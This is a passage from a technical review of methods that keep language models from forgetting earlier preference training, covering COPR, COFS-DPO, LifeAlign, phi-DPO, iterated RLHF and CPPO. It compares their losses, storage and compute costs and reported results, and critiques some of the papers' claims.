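COPR stores some prompts from each earlier task, with their responses and target shares. During a new round it measures how far the policy has moved from the old targets. Let $J_i$ be the average squared difference on the stored examples from task $i$, and let $d_i$ be its value at the start of the round. COPR requires $J_i$ to stay at or below $d_i$, and enforces this with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_i$, an adjustable weight on each old task:

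$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{1+\sum_i \lambda_i}\Big[J_{\text{new}} + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(J_i - d_i)\Big]$$

After each step, $\log\lambda_i$ changes by $\alpha\lambda_i(J_i - d_i)$, where $\alpha$ is a learning rate. The multiplier $\lambda_i$ grows while the model does worse on the old task than at the start of the round, and shrinks while it does better. With one old task, a starting multiplier of 1, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $J_i - d_i$ fixed at 0.2, the multiplier reaches 2 after about 25 steps and 4 after another 13. The old task's share of the weight rises from 50% to 67% and then 80%.

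COPR remeasures $d_i$ at the start of each round. If the model gets worse at the first task during the second round, the third round uses that weaker performance as its baseline. The multipliers therefore limit the damage in each round but do not fully return the model to the original targets.

#### Results

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-7B on dialogue, summaries and film reviews, as described earlier for DPO and IPO. They also retrained a model with RLHF on all the data each time a task arrived, and treated the result as an upper bound. A separate automatic scorer rated the answers for each task from 0 to 1.

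| Method | Dialogue | Summaries | Film reviews | Average | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 0.792 | 0.771 | 0.645 | 0.736 | −0.013 |
| RRHF with replay | 0.808 | 0.727 | 0.641 | 0.725 | −0.011 |
| DPO with replay | 0.828 | 0.775 | 0.672 | 0.758 | −0.024 |
| COPR | 0.866 | 0.789 | 0.680 | 0.778 | −0.019 |
| Retrained RLHF | 0.867 | 0.799 | 0.692 | 0.786 | – |

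EWC (elastic weight consolidation) penalizes changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks, and here it is added to ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. RRHF uses a ranking loss that falls to zero once the chosen response is more likely than the rejected one. Both methods caused less forgetting than COPR, but their final scores were lower on every task.

COPR came close to retrained RLHF and clearly beat DPO with replay. Better retention explains only a small part of its lead over DPO, which seems to come mainly from learning new tasks better on this data. On the first two tasks, COPR finished a combined 0.052 ahead. The backward transfer figures imply that 0.042 of this lead existed as soon as each model had learned the task, and that the other 0.010 came from less forgetting.

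The multipliers improve COPR's results. When Zhang and colleagues fixed every multiplier at 1, COPR's average fell to 0.759, about the same as DPO with replay, and backward transfer worsened to −0.028. Removing the constraints on old tasks lowered the average to 0.712. The DPO baseline replayed its old pairs without adjustable weights, so a fairer comparison would give DPO the same multipliers.

On a second benchmark, the model learned preferences from 18 subject areas of Reddit, divided into three groups. COPR averaged 0.877, DPO with replay 0.858 and retrained RLHF 0.879. The reported variation for DPO was 0.022, so the 0.019 gap between it and COPR could be due to chance. CPPO, which keeps updating a reward model, scored highest at 0.890.

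GPT-4 and human judges also favoured COPR's answers over DPO's, especially for coherence. The two sets of scores are not independent, because the human judges produced theirs by modifying GPT-4's.

### COFS-DPO: one adapter per domain

Another way to protect earlier preferences is to keep a separate adapter for each domain, since later training cannot overwrite a saved adapter. Qi and colleagues train each adapter with OFS-DPO (online fast-slow chasing DPO), the competing-module method mentioned earlier, and then combine the adapters in an extension called COFS-DPO (cross-domain OFS-DPO).

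#### The fast and slow adapters

OFS-DPO attaches two LoRA adapters to the same frozen model and trains both on the same pairs. The fast adapter has twice the learning rate of the slow one. Each minimizes the usual DPO loss plus a term that compares them. With $g_F$ and $g_S$ for the gaps between chosen and rejected responses under the fast and slow adapters, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_F = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(F) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{FS}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_S = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(S) - \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{FS}$$

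$$\mathcal{L}_{FS} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta(g_F - g_S)\big)\big]$$

The fast adapter lowers $\mathcal{L}_{FS}$ by widening its lead over the slow adapter, which raises it by catching up. Every five or ten steps, OFS-DPO compares the adapters' DPO losses and swaps their roles if the slow adapter's loss is lower.

The extra term causes both adapters to widen their own gaps. It adds $\alpha\,\sigma(-\beta(g_F-g_S))$ to the gradient weight of each pair, or $\alpha/2$ when the two gaps are equal. In that case, with $\alpha = 0.7$, the value Qi and colleagues used for summaries and dialogue, a pair at margin 4 has a weight of 0.37, about 20 times its weight under DPO. OFS-DPO therefore keeps increasing the margins of pairs that the model has already learned, and the loss sets no limit on those margins.

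GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the preferred answers in three datasets. With adapters of rank 16, OFS-DPO won 56.8% of the time on film reviews, compared with 48.8% for DPO. The gains were smaller on summaries (22.3% versus 19.4%) and dialogue (23.1% versus 19.2%). Each evaluation used only 120 test prompts, so the smaller gains are uncertain. A higher learning rate may explain some of the improvement, and running DPO at the fast adapter's rate would test this.

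#### Combining the adapters

For two domains, COFS-DPO works as follows:

1. Train fast and slow adapters on the first domain and save the fast one, $\theta_1$.
2. Start both adapters for the second domain from $\theta_1$, train them on the new pairs and save the fast one, $\theta_2$.
3. Keep a random sample of pairs from each domain.
4. Choose weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ between 0 and 1 so that the combined adapter $w_1\theta_1 + w_2\theta_2$ performs best on the stored pairs.

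The table gives the reward model's scores from the Reddit experiment described earlier, with relationship posts as the first domain and all other posts as the second.

| Model | Adapter rank | First domain, after its own round | First domain, combined | Second domain, combined | Second domain, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 16 | 5.756 | 6.398 | 5.641 | 4.785 |
| GPT-2 small | 256 | 5.816 | 6.430 | 5.664 | 4.793 |
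| Llama 3 | 16 | 5.867 | 7.285 | 7.094 | 5.473 |
| Llama 3 | 256 | 5.895 | 7.508 | 7.317 | 5.477 |

The combined adapter did far better than DPO on the second domain and also improved on the first domain. But DPO had forgotten nothing in this experiment, so the gains must come from something other than preventing forgetting. They also have little to do with how the fast adapter performs after its own round, since its score in the first domain at that point was at most about 0.1 above DPO's.

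Simple scaling is one possible explanation. The second adapter starts from the first, so it equals $\theta_1$ plus a change $\Delta$, and the combination is $(w_1+w_2)\,\theta_1 + w_2\Delta$. With weights of 0.8 and 0.9, for example, the first adapter's values are multiplied by 1.7. If training had left the adapters well short of their best scores, enlarging them could improve both domains even without any exchange of knowledge between the two. Qi and colleagues' theoretical analysis uses weights that add up to one, which rules out such scaling, but their algorithm does not require weights with that sum. To separate scaling from knowledge exchange, a developer could multiply a single DPO adapter by a factor chosen on the same stored pairs.

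COFS-DPO chose its two weights using stored pairs, which gave it information that sequential DPO lacked. With 100 pairs in total, the GPT-2 model scored 5.988 on the first domain and 5.156 on the second. With 500, it reached the 6.398 and 5.641 shown in the table. Scores were slightly lower with 2,000, at 6.312 and 5.605, so a few hundred pairs were enough to choose the weights.

#### What the theorem proves

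Qi and colleagues also offer a theoretical guarantee based on regret, defined here as the average loss of the final model minus that of the best fixed model. They derive a lower bound on regret for ordinary DPO and show that a second adapter lowers this bound by about $Gd$, where $G$ limits the gradient's size and $d$ limits how far the parameters move. They conclude that OFS-DPO has an advantage.

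The conclusion does not follow, because a lower bound only limits how small regret can be. OFS-DPO could have a smaller lower bound than DPO and still have equal or higher regret. To prove an improvement, Qi and colleagues would need an upper bound on OFS-DPO's regret that is below DPO's regret.

The bound also provides little information in either case. It subtracts several terms from DPO's initial loss of about 0.69. If each probabilistic inequality in the proof may fail 5% of the time, one of these terms is about 1.7 for a long run. The bound is then negative with one adapter or two, although this kind of regret cannot be negative. The theorem for two domains combines bounds of the same kind and has the same problem.

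### LifeAlign: replayed pairs and past weight updates

Li and colleagues had the opposite concern to Qi's, that training pushes learned pairs too much, and designed LifeAlign to address it. LifeAlign combines replay with a new loss and filters each round's weight changes before adding them to the model. After each task, it puts a random 20% of the task's pairs into a fixed-size buffer and mixes the buffer into the next task's data. When the buffer is full, it removes the oldest pairs first, so in a long sequence it eventually stops replaying the earliest preferences.

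#### The focal loss

LifeAlign multiplies the DPO loss by a gate that closes as the margin $m$ grows:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)^{2}\,\log\sigma(m)$$

Losses of this type are called focal losses because they focus training on examples that the model gets wrong. Li and colleagues describe the gate as close to 1 whenever the margin is zero or negative, which would leave DPO nearly unchanged for new pairs. At margin 0, however, $\sigma(m)$ is 0.5 and the gate is 0.25. The gradient weight also includes the slope of the gate itself:

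$$\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)^{2}\,\big[\,1-\sigma(m) - 2\,\sigma(m)\log\sigma(m)\,\big]$$

| Margin | Gate | Gradient weight, DPO | Gradient weight, LifeAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.09 |
| −2 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 1.08 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.12 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.00002 |

LifeAlign gives more weight than DPO to pairs that the model ranks wrongly and much less to pairs that it has learned. A new pair at margin 0 has about four times the weight of an old pair at margin 2 under DPO, and about 60 times under LifeAlign. This avoids needlessly increasing the margins of old pairs, but it also delays their protection, because replay has almost no effect until training on the new task has removed most of an old pair's margin.

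The benefit depends on which model serves as the reference. Li and colleagues call it the "unadapted" model, which could mean the original model in every round or the latest model before it receives a new adapter. If it is the original model, learned pairs keep their margins between tasks and the gate stays nearly closed. If it is the latest model, the reference resets with every task, so the gate reopens to 0.25 and old pairs start each round with the same weight as new ones.

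#### Filtering the weight changes

The second part of LifeAlign works on the weights after a task has finished. Li and colleagues treat the adapter's changes as a mixture of useful signal and noise. To separate the two, LifeAlign uses singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. LifeAlign keeps just enough of the strongest patterns to account for at least 90% of the total squared strength and discards the rest. For example, if the singular values are 10, 5, 2 and 1, their squares are 100, 25, 4 and 1. The first pattern accounts for 77% of the total and the first two for 96%, so LifeAlign keeps two.

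LifeAlign then compares what remains with the updates from past tasks. It treats each update as a vector, and the past updates span a subspace that contains every vector made by combining them. LifeAlign splits the new update into a part inside this subspace and a part perpendicular to it, then halves the first part and keeps the second unchanged. For example, if the only past update points along (1, 0), a new update of (−0.6, 0.8) becomes (−0.3, 0.8). LifeAlign adds the result to the model and stores it for comparison with updates from later tasks.

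The part of an update inside the subspace can agree with earlier learning, although Li and colleagues describe it as conflicting. An update of (0.6, 0.8) points partly in the same direction as the past one, and LifeAlign halves that part too. In their experiments, results were best when LifeAlign kept half of the overlapping part and worse when it removed all of it, which hints that some of the overlap is useful. They say that low settings preserve too little earlier knowledge, which makes sense only if some of the overlap supports that knowledge.

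#### Results on six tasks

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on six datasets in sequence, covering instruction following, human-like answers to questions, harmlessness, helpfulness, safety and truthfulness. They scored the model's answers with BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L, which count words and phrases shared with a reference text, and with a DeepSeek model. The table gives averages over all three measures, and the DeepSeek scores separately.

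| Method | Backward transfer, average | Final score, average | Backward transfer, DeepSeek | Final score, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | −13.36 | 22.34 | −9.21 | 39.72 |
| GEM | −11.90 | 25.93 | −10.47 | 45.15 |
| L2P | +1.85 | 18.81 | +3.26 | 34.04 |
| Replay | −4.46 | 32.22 | −6.66 | 49.11 |
| LifeAlign | +0.91 | 37.67 | +1.31 | 57.42 |
| Pooled training | – | 38.00 | – | 57.01 |

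LifeAlign avoided forgetting on average and nearly matched pooled training. Plain replay prevented about two thirds of the forgetting seen in sequential training and did much better than Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's GEM, which uses stored examples to restrict each gradient step.

L2P, which learns separate prompts instead of changing the model's weights, had the best backward transfer but the lowest final score. It did well on backward transfer because it had learned little that it could forget. Backward transfer therefore needs to be read alongside the final scores, as with EWC and RRHF in the COPR experiment.

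LifeAlign's advantage over replay was smaller on other models. Its final DeepSeek score was 60.1 on Mistral 7B, against 59.4 for replay, and 60.8 on Llama 3.1 8B, against 57.3. Replay's backward transfer was −3.5 on Mistral and −2.6 on Llama, compared with −6.7 on Qwen. LifeAlign also showed slight forgetting on Mistral, with a backward transfer of −1.7. When Li and colleagues reversed the order of the tasks on Qwen, replay's backward transfer improved to −3.4, while LifeAlign's stayed slightly positive, at +0.5.

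An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, shows that the weight filter helps more than the focal loss.

| Components | Backward transfer, BLEU-4 | Backward transfer, DeepSeek | Final score, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −7.67 | −7.02 | 49.11 |
| Focal loss only | −3.68 | −4.47 | 51.83 |
| Weight filter only | −1.39 | −0.01 | 55.63 |
| Both | +0.02 | +1.31 | 57.42 |

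By the DeepSeek scores, the weight filter alone removed virtually all of the forgetting, while the focal loss alone removed about a third.

The training recipe may explain the difference. Each task began with three passes of supervised fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.0001, followed by three passes of DPO at 0.000005. The fine-tuning rate is 20 times higher, so fine-tuning probably caused most of the weight change and may have caused most of the forgetting. The focal loss can affect only the DPO stage, but the filter can also remove damage from fine-tuning if it acts on an update that includes both stages.

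For the same reason, the −13.36 for sequential training is weak evidence of how much DPO itself forgets. BLEU-4 adds to the uncertainty because it penalizes any change in wording. Backward transfer for sequential training was −19.06 on BLEU-4 and −9.21 with DeepSeek as judge, so some of the apparent forgetting may be a change of style. A run with DPO alone at each stage would show how much of the forgetting that LifeAlign addresses comes from DPO.

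### φ-DPO: preferring outputs that retain knowledge

Some researchers use DPO itself to protect against forgetting. In *φ-DPO*, Truong, Tran and colleagues (2026) train image question-answering models on a sequence of tasks. For each question, the chosen response shows good retention and adaptation, and the rejected response shows forgetting. The reference model is the one from the previous task.

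φ-DPO uses the ordinary DPO loss with a reset reference, but its labels reward retention. In a normal batch, the chosen response is the one people prefer now, whether or not it agrees with what the model learned before. The success of φ-DPO would therefore not show that sequential DPO on ordinary preferences avoids forgetting.

Truong and colleagues support the approach with two bounds on the KL divergence between the old and new models. With $C_1$ and $C_2$ as constants, they are

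$$\frac{1}{C_1}\big(\log 2 - \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\big)^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t-1}\,\|\,\pi_t) \;\le\; C_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$$

The left-hand bound implies that a small DPO loss forces the new model away from the old one, although the paper interprets it to mean that a small loss keeps them close. If the models are identical, every margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, which makes the left-hand side zero. As training lowers the loss, the left-hand side grows, so the new model has to move away. When the loss approaches zero, the left-hand bound requires a KL divergence of at least $0.48/C_1$, while the right-hand bound requires one near zero. Both can hold only while the loss stays well above zero. The bounds therefore don't establish that minimizing the DPO loss preserves old knowledge.

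The φ in φ-DPO refers to fairness between groups of examples. In ordinary DPO, each group contributes to the gradient in proportion to its share of the data. If 90% of the questions are about biology and 10% about grammar, biology largely determines how the weights change. In ScienceQA, a set of illustrated school science questions, accuracy was much lower on topics with few examples. φ-DPO changes the loss to counteract this imbalance, and Truong and colleagues report better results than earlier continual-learning methods on several benchmarks.

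Imbalance also matters for text preferences. When most pairs in a batch are about style, a small number of replayed safety pairs can have little effect on training. COPR's multipliers are one way to restore their influence.

### Storage, privacy and compute

The methods need different things from earlier rounds.

| Method | What it keeps | Extra work in a new round |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | A sample of old pairs | Training on the sample |
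| COPR | Old prompts, ranked responses and their target shares | Training on the sample and updating one multiplier per old task |
| COFS-DPO | One adapter per domain and a sample of pairs from each | Training two adapters, then choosing the weights |
| LifeAlign | A buffer of old pairs and one weight update per past task | Training on the buffer, then filtering the new update |
| φ-DPO | The previous model | Producing retained and forgotten outputs to compare |

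Text takes much less space than weights. If a pair with its prompt takes 4 kilobytes, 1,000 pairs need 4 megabytes. An adapter with 84 million parameters, the size Bhandari and colleagues used, needs 168 megabytes at two bytes per parameter. COPR saves the target shares so that it does not have to run the old models again, which adds only a few numbers per stored example. COFS-DPO and LifeAlign need another adapter-sized set of numbers for every domain or task, but even dozens of these take less space than one full copy of an 8-billion-parameter model.

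Replay takes less compute than retraining on all the data each time a task arrives. Suppose six tasks have equal amounts of data and the buffer never fills up. Over the whole sequence, LifeAlign's 20% sample means training on 9 tasks' worth of data, and a 5% sample means 6.75, compared with 21 for full retraining. If the developer needs only one final model, a single run on all six tasks pooled together takes just 6. OFS-DPO roughly doubles the training work in each domain because it updates two adapters on the same pairs. None of the methods needs new responses or labels for old tasks, but φ-DPO needs a retained and a forgotten output for each example in the current task.

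COPR, COFS-DPO and LifeAlign all keep text from earlier tasks, which may include what users wrote to the model, and this makes privacy harder to protect. For this reason, Li and colleagues list a version of LifeAlign without replay as future work. COFS-DPO relies on adapters, but it still needs labelled pairs from every domain to choose how to weight the adapters. A few hundred pairs were enough in Qi and colleagues' test, so a developer could perhaps write them for this purpose or obtain consent for each one.

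After training, the stored text is the easiest part of a user's data to delete, but an adapter trained on that text may still reflect it. With separate adapters, a developer could retrain only the one for the affected domain. In COFS-DPO, however, the second adapter starts from the first, so the developer would have to retrain both.

### When a stored preference goes out of date

All of these methods treat departures from the earlier model as undesirable. Their experiments don't include preferences that people later reverse. When that happens, the mechanisms that prevent forgetting would make it harder for the developer to train the model on the new preference.

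Suppose COPR has stored pairs that favour emoji and the new batch rejects emoji. As the model learns the new preference, it moves away from the old targets and the multiplier rises. If the model cannot satisfy both preferences, the multiplier keeps rising until the outdated pairs outweigh the new ones. In LifeAlign, the outdated pairs develop negative margins, so the focal loss gives them its highest weights. The weight filter then halves the part of the new update that directly opposes the old one. In COFS-DPO, the outdated pairs influence the choice of weights.

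A developer can delete the outdated pairs from storage so that COPR, COFS-DPO and LifeAlign no longer directly preserve the preferences in them. With LifeAlign, the developer would also need to drop the corresponding past update from the comparison. But one update can contain both the preference for emoji and the tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and the filter cannot stop protecting the emoji preference without also ceasing to protect the refusals.

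## Keeping a reward model and training online

COPR, COFS-DPO and LifeAlign record people's preferences in stored pairs, adapters and weight updates, so removing an outdated preference means changing several components. A separate reward model keeps current preferences in one network. When people tire of emoji, the developer collects new comparisons, retrains that network and uses it to score the policy's new responses. Nobody has to compare those responses first, whereas DPO can learn only from responses that already have a label.

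A developer who keeps a reward model can still use DPO, because online DPO can turn the reward scores into preference pairs. Reinforcement learning uses the scores directly, and recent experiments suggest that it also causes less forgetting.

### Where the old preferences are kept

Let $r_T$ be the reward model after its latest update. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty towards the original model $\pi_0$ aims at a policy proportional to $\pi_0\, e^{r_T/\beta}$. DPO with a fixed reference has the same kind of target, but its reward comes only from the newest batch of pairs. With a reward model, a developer can choose what the policy should retain by choosing which labels to train the reward model on. For example, they can use safety labels from every year but style labels from only this year.

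Reinforcement learning also needs only prompts. After a DPO round on wine, the cooking assistant's answers about recipes can shift because the loss contains no recipe pairs. In a reinforcement learning round, the developer can mix in old recipe prompts, and the reward model scores the policy's new answers to them. Replaying prompts this way uses no stored responses, so it doesn't keep widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses in the same old pairs.

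A DPO policy's implicit reward could in principle serve the same purpose, but Tang and colleagues found that their policies' implicit rewards ranked the policies' own responses no better than chance.

### Iterated RLHF

The best-known example of this approach comes from Anthropic. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, updated their models about once a week in a cycle:

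1. Crowdworkers talk to the current policy and choose between two responses at each turn.
2. The developers retrain the reward model with the new comparisons.
3. They train the policy by reinforcement learning against the new reward model.
4. They deploy the new policy to the crowdworkers and start again.

Bai and colleagues report that this significantly improved the models in the crowdworkers' judgement and added more high-quality responses to the dataset. They repeated the comparison with dataset size held fixed, to check that the gain did not come just from having more data. Crowdworkers also preferred the final model's answers to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues warn against treating this as a measure of real-world performance.

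Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024) report in *CPPO* that the retraining used old data as well as new. In Anthropic's results, a reward model trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting which response people found less harmful, and one trained mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance at predicting which response people found more helpful. A reward model trained on a mixture learned both. Updating a helpfulness reward model on harmlessness labels without the old helpfulness data would therefore be risky.

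But a reward model trained on old and new labels with equal weight adapts to a reversal in preferences as slowly as pooled DPO does. The developer still has to delete or discount outdated labels, and a separate reward model only extends the effect of doing so to every prompt.

#### What it costs

The cycle needs a steady supply of human labels on the newest responses. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) say that open-source groups usually can't afford this. The researchers instead train a preference model on public datasets and use it to label the responses, so the labels can be out of date from the start.

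Compute also grows. A developer who adds a batch each week and retrains on all the data so far processes 1,378 batches in a year, compared with 52 when training on each batch once. PPO also typically uses four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that predicts future reward. With 8 billion parameters each, at two bytes per parameter, their weights take 64 gigabytes. DPO needs 16 gigabytes if the developer has stored the reference log-probabilities. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) says that PPO training is unstable and needs a lot of tuning, and in iterated RLHF that tuning may have to be repeated as the data change.

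### CPPO: deciding what to learn and what to keep

Zhang, Lei and colleagues wanted to avoid retraining on old data, partly because of the cost and partly for privacy. Their method, continual proximal policy optimization (CPPO), updates the policy on each new task with no access to earlier data. In simplified form, it maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[a(x,y)\, L_{\text{PPO}}(x,y) \;-\; b(x,y)\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)\big)^2\Big]$$

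Here $L_{\text{PPO}}$ is the usual PPO objective, and the squared term penalizes any change from the previous policy $\pi_{t-1}$. The learning weight $a$ and the retention weight $b$ depend on how likely the policy is to generate a response and how highly the reward model scores it.

| Probability of the response | Reward | Learning weight | Retention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Raised | Raised |
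| High | Low | Raised | Lowered |
| Low | High | Raised | Lowered |
| Low | Low | Lowered | Lowered |

"High" and "low" mean more than a set number of standard deviations above or below the average. The published settings use 0.85. Responses in between keep weights of 1. One version of CPPO calculates the weights from a formula, and another fits them to each batch of responses.

An advantage of this rule over the methods in the previous section is that it protects a frequent habit less when the reward model scores it poorly. Suppose the reward model has just learned that people dislike emoji, and the policy still uses them everywhere. An answer full of emoji then has a high probability and a low reward. If both are 1.7 standard deviations from the average, the formula doubles the learning weight and halves the retention weight. CPPO therefore protects the outdated habit less than anything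 else the policy does often, whereas COPR's multipliers would protect it more.

CPPO's protection for preferences that still hold is weaker than its derivation suggests. The derivation penalizes changes on prompts from the previous task, but CPPO has no access to old data, so it applies the penalty to the current task's prompts and relies on the effect carrying over.

#### The summarization experiment

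Zhang and colleagues used the split of Reddit posts that Qi and colleagues later adopted, with relationship posts first. The policy was GPT-2 small, and a larger preference model, trained on the human comparisons for both tasks, scored the summaries. The ROUGE scores use the Reddit users' own summaries as the reference.

| Method | First task, after round 1 | Change on first task in round 2 | Final score, both tasks | Final ROUGE |
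|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO in sequence | 2.629 | −0.144 | 2.502 | 0.186 |
| Iterated RLHF | 2.629 | −0.061 | 2.666 | 0.200 |
| PPO with EWC | 2.833 | −0.040 | 2.801 | 0.196 |
| CPPO, fitted weights | 3.180 | +0.161 | 3.207 | 0.179 |

Most of CPPO's final lead over iterated RLHF seems to come from CPPO being a better optimizer than PPO on this problem. CPPO finished 0.541 ahead, even though iterated RLHF retrained on both tasks together, but it was already 0.551 ahead after the first round, before there was an earlier task to forget. An ablation supports this reading. Removing the retention term lowered CPPO's score on the first task alone to 2.012 and made training unstable, so the term evidently steadies PPO even when there is nothing to retain.

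The scores may also overstate the quality of CPPO's summaries. Its ROUGE was the lowest in the table. The automatic scorer gave the human-written summaries 2.903 and CPPO's 3.207, which is surprising for a model as small as GPT-2 small. In a separate test on 100 posts with a larger GPT-2 model, people rated the human summaries 4.90, CPPO's 4.73 and PPO's 4.37. The gap between the first two could be chance, but the ratings don't suggest that CPPO writes better summaries than people. The scorer learned from the same comparisons as the reward model, so a policy that exploits the reward model's errors may also score well on the automatic scorer.

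#### The rerun on six tasks

CPPO did much worse when Li and colleagues included it in their six-task comparison with LifeAlign.

| Method | Backward transfer, average | Final score, average | Backward transfer, DeepSeek | Final score, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | −13.36 | 22.34 | −9.21 | 39.72 |
| EWC | −8.75 | 26.09 | −11.82 | 46.15 |
| CPPO | −8.40 | 25.89 | −10.20 | 46.05 |
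| Replay | −4.46 | 32.22 | −6.66 | 49.11 |

CPPO roughly matched EWC, which is a fairer comparison than replay because replay used stored examples. By the DeepSeek scores, CPPO forgot slightly more than plain sequential training, though its final score was higher.

This was probably not a test of CPPO as designed. Li and colleagues say that every baseline went through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, and they list settings for CPPO's weights but no reward model. If they applied the weights within a DPO pipeline, the policy would have trained on stored responses, and the reward used to set each weight would have come from something other than a reward model. The result is better evidence against using CPPO's weights in another pipeline than against reinforcement learning with an updated reward model.

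### Does on-policy reinforcement learning forget less?

Two research groups compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning and found a large difference. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time: following instructions, answering knowledge questions or solving arithmetic puzzles. They then measured the average drop in performance on the other tasks, plus mathematics and two safety tests.

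Fine-tuning used correct answers written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Reinforcement learning used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several responses to a prompt and rewards each one relative to the others in its group. A program scored each answer 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was incorrect. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points, with negative losses indicating gains.

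| Model | Task | Gain, fine-tuning | Loss elsewhere, fine-tuning | Gain, GRPO | Loss elsewhere, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
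| Qwen 2.5 7B | Arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The pattern held for general conversation too. Before training, the Llama model won 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. After training on arithmetic puzzles, it won 42.0% with GRPO and none with fine-tuning. This test and the safety tests come closest to measuring whether earlier preference training survives.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach, so that neither would look better merely because its settings changed the model less. As the new skill improved, older abilities hardly changed with GRPO but consistently got worse with fine-tuning.

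#### Fresh responses or negative examples

Supervised fine-tuning is a poor substitute for DPO because it never trains the model to make a response less likely. GRPO does, and it also trains on responses newly sampled from the model, so either difference could explain why it forgets less than supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two differences by comparing four training methods on the chemistry questions.

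| Source of responses | Correct responses only | Correct and incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| The model being trained | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| A fixed dataset | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |

REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO behaved much like supervised fine-tuning. Fresh responses therefore mattered, while negative examples made little difference.

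SimPO is the closest of the four to ordinary DPO because both compare stored responses, and Shenfeld and colleagues' version is closer still because it omits the length correction. But it has no reference model, and the incorrect responses came from an outside model. A similar result for DPO is plausible, but one task with a related loss doesn't establish it. The experiment also didn't test DPO on fresh pairs, so it doesn't show whether online DPO shares the advantage of reinforcement learning.

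#### Small changes as the explanation

Many tasks have more than one right answer, and Shenfeld and colleagues argue that on-policy training tends to find the one nearest to what the model already does. Suppose a model writes correct answer A 60% of the time, correct answer B 10% and wrong answer C 30%. Reinforcement learning removes C and keeps the ratio of A to B, which gives A 86% and B 14%. Fine-tuning on a dataset in which every answer is B gives B 100%. Both new policies are always right, but their KL divergence from the original model, averaged over the new policy's answers, is 0.36 after reinforcement learning and 2.3 after fine-tuning.

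They prove a general version of this for rewards of 0 and 1. Under certain conditions, policy gradient methods converge to the always-correct policy with the lowest KL divergence from the starting model, even without a KL penalty.

To test whether the divergence predicts forgetting, they trained a small network to recognize items of clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit. The divergence, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%. For the language models, the divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

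The same experiment showed that training on stored data can also limit forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the set of correct labels closest to the network's original answers. Fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This suggests choosing DPO pairs whose preferred response the model already writes fairly often, although the experiment did not use pairs.

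Chen and colleagues agree that fresh responses reduce forgetting but doubt that the divergence explains it. Across their runs, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. A small Llama model fine-tuned on its own correct answers to knowledge questions had a divergence of 39 and lost 34.6 points on other tasks. When it was fine-tuned on the larger Llama's answers, its divergence was higher, at 48, but it lost only 28.9 points. Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from 100 examples, so noise may account for part of the disagreement.

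They also trained with and without GRPO's KL penalty, and forgetting was about the same except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. This is consistent with the results of Shenfeld and colleagues, who trained without the penalty. The responses a policy trains on can keep it close to its starting point even without a KL penalty.

#### How fresh the responses must be

Sampling new responses at every step takes a lot of compute. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own correct answers. The model forgot a lot when they collected the answers once, before training, but little or nothing when they collected new ones at the start of each pass over the data. With new answers for each pass, its accuracy was also similar to or better than with ordinary fine-tuning. This is encouraging for iterative DPO, which also samples responses in rounds.

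Training on fresh responses does not always prevent forgetting. Chen and colleagues ran a simulation with bell curves in place of a language model, and moved the new target further from anything the model produced at the start. Beyond a certain distance, reinforcement learning also caused forgetting. A reversed preference can put the new target this far away.

### From checked answers to human preferences

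In both studies, the reward depended on whether an answer was right or wrong, and the new task did not contradict an old one. Human preferences differ from this setup in ways that could weaken the result.

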